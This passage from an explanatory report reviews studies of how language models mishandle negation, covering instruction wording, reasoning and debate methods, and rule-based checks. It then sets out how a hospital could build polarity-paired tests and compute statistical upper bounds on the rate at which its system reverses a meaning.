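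Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, did measure it. They gave models 100 short tasks that required an answer of an exact length and changed only the wording of that requirement. These are the average success rates for 11 models, with eight words as the example:

| Instruction | Success |
|---|---|
| Do not fail to answer using exactly eight words | 50.1% |
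| Answer using exactly eight words | 49.5% |
| Avoid giving an answer that is not exactly eight words | 46.9% |
| Never use more or fewer than eight words | 40.8% |
| Do not use more or fewer than eight words | 39.0% |
| Avoid using any number of words other than eight | 28.9% |

Replacing "Do not use more or fewer than" with the affirmative version would gain about 10 points. But negation can't be the whole cause, because the double negative "Do not fail to" did as well as the affirmative version. Success also varied among affirmative wordings. For the nine models in this comparison, it was 54.9% with the original affirmative instruction, 48.2% with a longer one and 36.7% with "The total number of words in your answer should be exactly eight". The worst "avoid" wording scored 33.8%, only 3 points below the weakest affirmative one. Keeping the instruction short and putting the target early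 therefore seem to matter at least as much as avoiding negation.

Telling the model what to do instead may also help. *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026) tried to stop a persona's attitude to risk from affecting unrelated answers. An instruction that stated where the attitude applied and what to do otherwise worked better than a prohibition alone.

Rewording a prohibition as a positive instruction works best when the developer knows the acceptable outcome in advance. If there are only two bowls, "Put the ceramic bowl in the microwave" is a good replacement for a ban on the steel one. "Do not give this patient penicillin" has no such replacement because it leaves many treatments open, and a list of permitted drugs could omit a good one. An automatic rewriter can also lose the negation. One model turned "any food except the chips" into "any food".

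### Restating the negation and checking the answer

There is only indirect evidence for asking a model to restate a negated question before answering, though the idea seems sensible. In earlier work that Rezaei and Blanco cite, a program added an affirmative interpretation beside each negated sentence. For "Extinct volcanoes have not erupted in recent history", it might add "Extinct volcanoes erupted a long time ago". RoBERTa-large scored 67.1% on CondaQA with these additions, about 2 points more than Rezaei and Blanco got from the same model without them.

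Kim, Koo and Lim (2025), in *Semantic Inversion, Identical Replies*, tested more general ways of making a model reason before it answers. They used yes/no, multiple-choice, fill-in-the-blank and open questions, each with a passage containing the answer. The table shows the share of questions that a model answered correctly and then answered the same way when they were negated, averaged over the four formats, so lower is better.

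| Model | Direct answer | Reason in steps | Split into smaller tasks | Criticise and revise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 39.8% | 34.8% | 41.0% | 38.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47.4% | 40.1% | 44.2% | 36.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 42.4% | 35.5% | 34.4% | 35.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 40.8% | 29.0% | 35.2% | 34.7% |

Reasoning in steps lowered the average for every model, although it made GPT-3.5 Turbo worse on yes/no questions. Training a model to reason at greater length had a much larger effect. On open questions, it reduced Qwen2.5 7B's repeated answers from 46.9% to 17.4%, while accuracy on plain questions fell by about 3 points. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the reasoning version also had extra training.

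Kim and colleagues combined GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama and Claude through debate and through majority voting, and only debate helped. It reduced repeated answers to an average of 24.5%, compared with 39.8% for the best single model, and to 6.5% on yes/no questions. Majority voting gave an average of 46.5%, worse than two of the three models on their own.

Voting is particularly weak on negated questions because they can have several correct answers, which split the vote. If the wrong answer is "Madrid", for example, models that miss the negation all give it, while models that apply the negation may split their votes between "Paris" and "Rome". This may be why voting did worse than every individual model on open and fill-in-the-blank questions, but not on yes/no questions.

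Rules are better suited to checking exact words than meaning. Rana suggests filtering a model's output for forbidden words, which a simple program could do reliably. A hospital could catch reversals by running NegEx on both a medical note and its summary, then flagging any finding marked absent in one and present in the other. This check would repeat NegEx's mistakes about scope, so a person would have to review the flagged cases. Neither Rana nor Kim and colleagues tested a rule-based check, so its benefit is plausible but unmeasured.

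### A test for a deployed system

The hospital can't learn from published scores how often its own system will fail, because the system has its own prompts, documents and users. A useful test starts with real requests from the intended setting, with private details removed. For each request, the testers write a matching version with the opposite polarity and run both through the complete system, including any search tool or output filter. For a summariser, they change the source instead, for example from "no fracture" to "fracture", and check that the summary changes too.

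The pairs should cover the forms of negation found in real user messages and documents. In a hospital these might include "not", "without", "denies", "no evidence of", "unsafe" and "failed to", along with sentences where the negation applies to only one item in a list. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy of Negation for NLP and Neural Retrievers* (2025) points out that double negatives don't always cancel out, so each one needs individual judgement.

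Yes/no questions need a balanced design, so that a system can't pass by favouring one answer. Two drug combinations and two wordings are enough to show the idea:

| Question | Safe combination | Dangerous combination |
|---|---|---|
| Is it safe to take these together? | Yes | No |
| Is it unsafe to take these together? | No | Yes |

A system that overlooks the prefix "un-" passes the first row and fails the second. Testers should leave out questions such as "Isn't it safe to take these together?" because they are as ambiguous as those beginning "Is it not correct that...?"

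At least two people who know the subject should decide the right answers before seeing the system's output. If they disagree about what a question means, it belongs in a separate group. The best response there may be to ask the user what they meant. Testers can then sort the remaining results as follows:

| Result | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| Both versions right | The system handled this negation |
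| One version right, the other with its meaning reversed | A likely negation error |
| Both versions wrong | Missing knowledge, or a more general fault |
| Warning or finding left out | An omission, which may also be dangerous |
| Refusal or unclear reply | No evidence that the system handled the negation |

Reversals should be counted separately from other errors, because a few dangerous ones could go unnoticed among many harmless mistakes in an overall accuracy figure. If another model sorts the errors, people should check a sample of its decisions. Castricato and colleagues had two people label 200 replies without seeing GPT-4's labels. GPT-4 agreed with one person on 98.5% of the replies and with the other on 94.5%.

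A hospital choosing between models should also try several wordings of its instructions. When Zhan and colleagues changed the length requirement to "Use no word count except", 24% of the pairwise rankings between models reversed, and Claude Opus 4.8 fell from first to fifth.

### How many trials are enough

Suppose the system completes 300 independent trials without a reversal. Its true failure rate may still be above zero. If the rate is *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

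(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1.0%.

A handy approximation is 3 divided by the number of trials. A bound of 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. Even a few failures raise the bound noticeably:

| Reversals in 300 trials | Observed rate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| 2 | 0.7% | 2.1% |
| 5 | 1.7% | 3.5% |

Whether 1% is good enough depends on how many negated statements the system handles and how much harm a reversal could do.

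The calculation requires independent trials, and repeated answers to one prompt are not independent, so Rana calculated the uncertainty by resampling prompts, not individual answers. If the hospital runs 20 prompts 15 times each, it has 300 answers but may have learned about only 20 situations. Counting each prompt once gives an upper bound of about 14%. Rewording the same question several times causes a similar problem.

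The bound also applies only to the mixture of cases in the test. If the 300 trials cover six forms of negation equally, each form has 50 trials, and a test with no errors gives an upper bound of about 6% on the error rate for each form. To lower each bound to 1%, the hospital would need about 1,800 trials in total.

The hospital needs a random sample of real cases to estimate the failure rate in everyday use. A separate set of difficult cases is better for finding weaknesses, but the system will probably fail on those more often than it does in practice. Both sets need fresh cases after a repair, because a system tuned until it passes 300 known questions may still fail on new ones.
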